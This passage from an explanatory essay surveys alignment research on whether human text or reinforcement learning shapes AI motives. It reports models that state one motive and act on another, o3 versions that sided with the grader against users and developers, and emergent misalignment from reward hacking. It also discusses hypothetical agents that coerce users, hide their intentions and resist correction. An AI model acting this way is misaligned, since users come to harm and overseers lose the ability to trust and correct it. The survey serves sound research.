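After the later training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that such stories make AI hostile. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, removing everything unpleasant from the training text could make models behave worse.

The experiment shows that a small amount of text can change how a model answers questions about AI conduct. Even the filtered model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of web text, so the experiment doesn't compare training on human data with training on none. Each scenario was a single question with two options, and the later training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

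Human writing also teaches deception more directly, through accounts of fraud, blackmail and espionage. It describes how developers monitor their models, and Tice and colleagues suggest filtering out detailed discussions of that subject. But leaving out human text wouldn't keep a system honest. Silver and Sutton list poker and Stratego among the games that programs have mastered through self-play, and playing either one well involves bluffing. A self-taught system would lack an account of what people believe and fear, so its first lies to them might be clumsy, but it could learn to deceive them from experience if deception were rewarded.

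### Predicting people and resembling them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that predicting people is different from being like them. A detective can learn to anticipate a burglar without wanting to steal. A language model has to predict what burglars, detectives and everyone else would write, which is harder than being any one of them, and the way it does this need not resemble a human mind. On this view, a friendly conversation is evidence that the model can work out what a friendly person would say, but it provides very little evidence about what the model would do with more power.

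Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant. At one end, an alien agent plays the character for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own. Outside conversations, trained models mostly produce the same kind of text as base models, which counts against a hidden agent with steady goals.

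But they also found an exception when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user said that a coin toss would decide its task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not write its own reply, yet it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The Assistant character's preferences had evidently affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. A decent person would share this preference, though, so the result doesn't reveal an alien agent.

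Another worry is that a model may describe one set of motives but act on another. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around a fictional shipping business. They trained a base model on 190 million tokens of generated documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter rather than maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In test decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

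The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, though, it recalled and endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did, so an interview would have given little warning of the difference.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence too. With a different model and ordinary fine-tuning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points. When the team instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the more profitable ship.

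These motives came from a modest number of generated documents about an invented business, so 164 examples might not undo habits learned from trillions of tokens of human writing. Baines and colleagues also warn that AI companies may use better methods. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer a model's motives from its fluent account of them.

### Motives that reinforcement learning adds

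During reinforcement learning, a grader scores what the model does. A model might score well because it has the same goals as its developers, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. If the grader always rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

In July 2026, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The team trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The more the copies' behaviour differs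 in line with the grader's stated preferences, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
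| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. A second model, which other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, showed more than twice the original's preference for the grader.

All the versions of o3 were pretrained on the same kind of human text, which did not prevent reward-seeking from growing and may even have contributed to it. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it, and a model can learn about graders most easily from writing about AI training. A self-taught chess program doesn't meet this definition, because it gets high scores without representing a grader.

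Reward-seeking is also a fairly familiar human motive. Pupils study for the exam and employees work to please the auditor, so a defender of the persona account could say that reinforcement learning has selected another human character. That would make the behaviour easier to understand but no safer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests, which check whether it pursues what people intend, and then behave differently when nobody is grading it.

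Learning to cheat can also make a model badly misaligned in general, much as learning to write insecure code did. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, when they taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat and then trained it in some of the environments that Anthropic uses for its real models.

The reward-seeking result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. OpenAI probably gave o3 far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had, so both results could be right. In that case, it would matter how much of this training a model can have before it starts seeking reward.

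Van der Weij and colleagues are trying to answer questions of that kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several training set-ups and models.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run has 10,000 attempts. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward, and with 1,000 kinds it has about 10. A habit of working out what the grader will reward has 10,000 chances in both cases. In the paper's toy mathematical model, making reward-seeking less probable at the start of training helps, but enough extra task variety cancels the benefit. Variety has to grow by a roughly constant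 factor to offset each tenfold reduction in the starting probability. If real training works like this, the right pretraining text can delay reward-seeking but can't rule it out, and developers who want general ability have a strong reason to keep adding variety.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's motives if the reward targets them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in fields that the training had not covered. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always weaken good behaviour. But these models had already learned from human text what fairness is, so we can infer little from the result about whether reward could teach it without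 such text.

### The safety case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to step in. But they also see three possible safety benefits.

First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and might notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and stop. Second, developers can correct its reward as they go. In their proposal, the agent's reward combines measurements from the world, and feedback from users adjusts the combination. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

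w<sub>1</sub> × steps + w<sub>2</sub> × sleep − w<sub>3</sub> × resting heart rate.

If the user reports exhaustion, the system could lower w<sub>1</sub>, the weight on steps, and raise w<sub>2</sub>. Likewise, an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people became alarmed, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Drug trials and other physical experiments may also slow an AI that is trying to improve itself, because they take time.

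The second benefit depends on human judgement, so Silver and Sutton's proposal still relies on human data for safety. They write that a small amount of human data may support a great deal of autonomous learning, but that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are probably the future of AI but thinks this plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that every reward of this kind has a dangerous way to score highly. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could strap the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. If user feedback is part of the reward, the agent could coerce the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if every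 setting is dangerous.

An agent may also come to want something other than its reward. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they have learned to value other things and don't want the drug to change them. Similarly, a capable agent might resist developers who want to correct its goals. Byrnes grants that today's method of switching an agent off, changing the reward and trying again works well, and he expects it to keep working for a while. He argues that it would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions.

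The main disagreement is over whether feedback will arrive in time. Silver and Sutton expect it to, because the agent's mistakes will be visible and gradual. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to ensure that its mistakes are neither visible nor gradual. No experiment with current systems can settle this, but the o3 results favour Byrnes on one point, since those models acted on what they thought the grader wanted even when it conflicted with their developers' wishes.

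In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being could notice signs of distress and change course. He thought this might eventually be safer than present methods, but said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that "we're not there yet". Byrnes replies that nobody has written down a reward that means "support human well-being" and can't be exploited.

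Byrnes also explains why he trusts current language models more. Pretraining makes a model write what people would write, so it picks up human habits automatically. An agent that learns from reward has no such mechanism. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will queue only if it already wants some. It could likewise learn everything about kindness and be kind only when that got it something else it wanted. He argues that most people are different because they are born with social drives that make fitting in and helping others rewarding in themselves, and that nobody knows how to write those drives as a reward function.

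A designer could let a language model judge whether an agent was being kind, but the reward would then depend on human data, and a capable agent could learn to fool the model. Giving an agent only short-term goals would limit what it could gain by seizing control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions of their approach. An agent that makes plans no person would have thought of could achieve more, but it would also be harder to keep safe because people may not understand those plans in time.

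### Upbringing and nature

Scott Viteri is more hopeful about machines that learn from a life among people. His *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that a capable AI's training data and procedure matter more to its character than its chips or network design. He imagines an AI with a loving family, playmates and a place in society, and expects it to be much less alien than most alignment researchers would expect. If he is right, the important question about a self-taught system is who it grows up with. One that grew up alone in a simulator might turn out very differently from one that grew up among people, even if neither ever copied human text.

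Byrnes's account of human kindness suggests a difficulty with raising an AI like a child. Children start with drives, including a wish to play and to be liked. A chess program placed in a loving home would learn nothing from the family, because its training would not make their company matter to it. Somebody would have to design an AI that responds to its upbringing as a child does, which Byrnes considers an unsolved problem.

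Viteri's second argument would apply even to a mind that grew up without people. He thinks few kinds of mind work well, so capable minds should come to share concepts, and eventually values. He argues that octopuses would have needed a global economy before they could build computers, and therefore an ability to cooperate on a huge scale, which he expects would have given them reasonably human values. He concedes that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also cooperate well internally. Even if the argument is sound, it offers little immediate safety. Viteri expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it may one day regret having killed people in its "teenage years".
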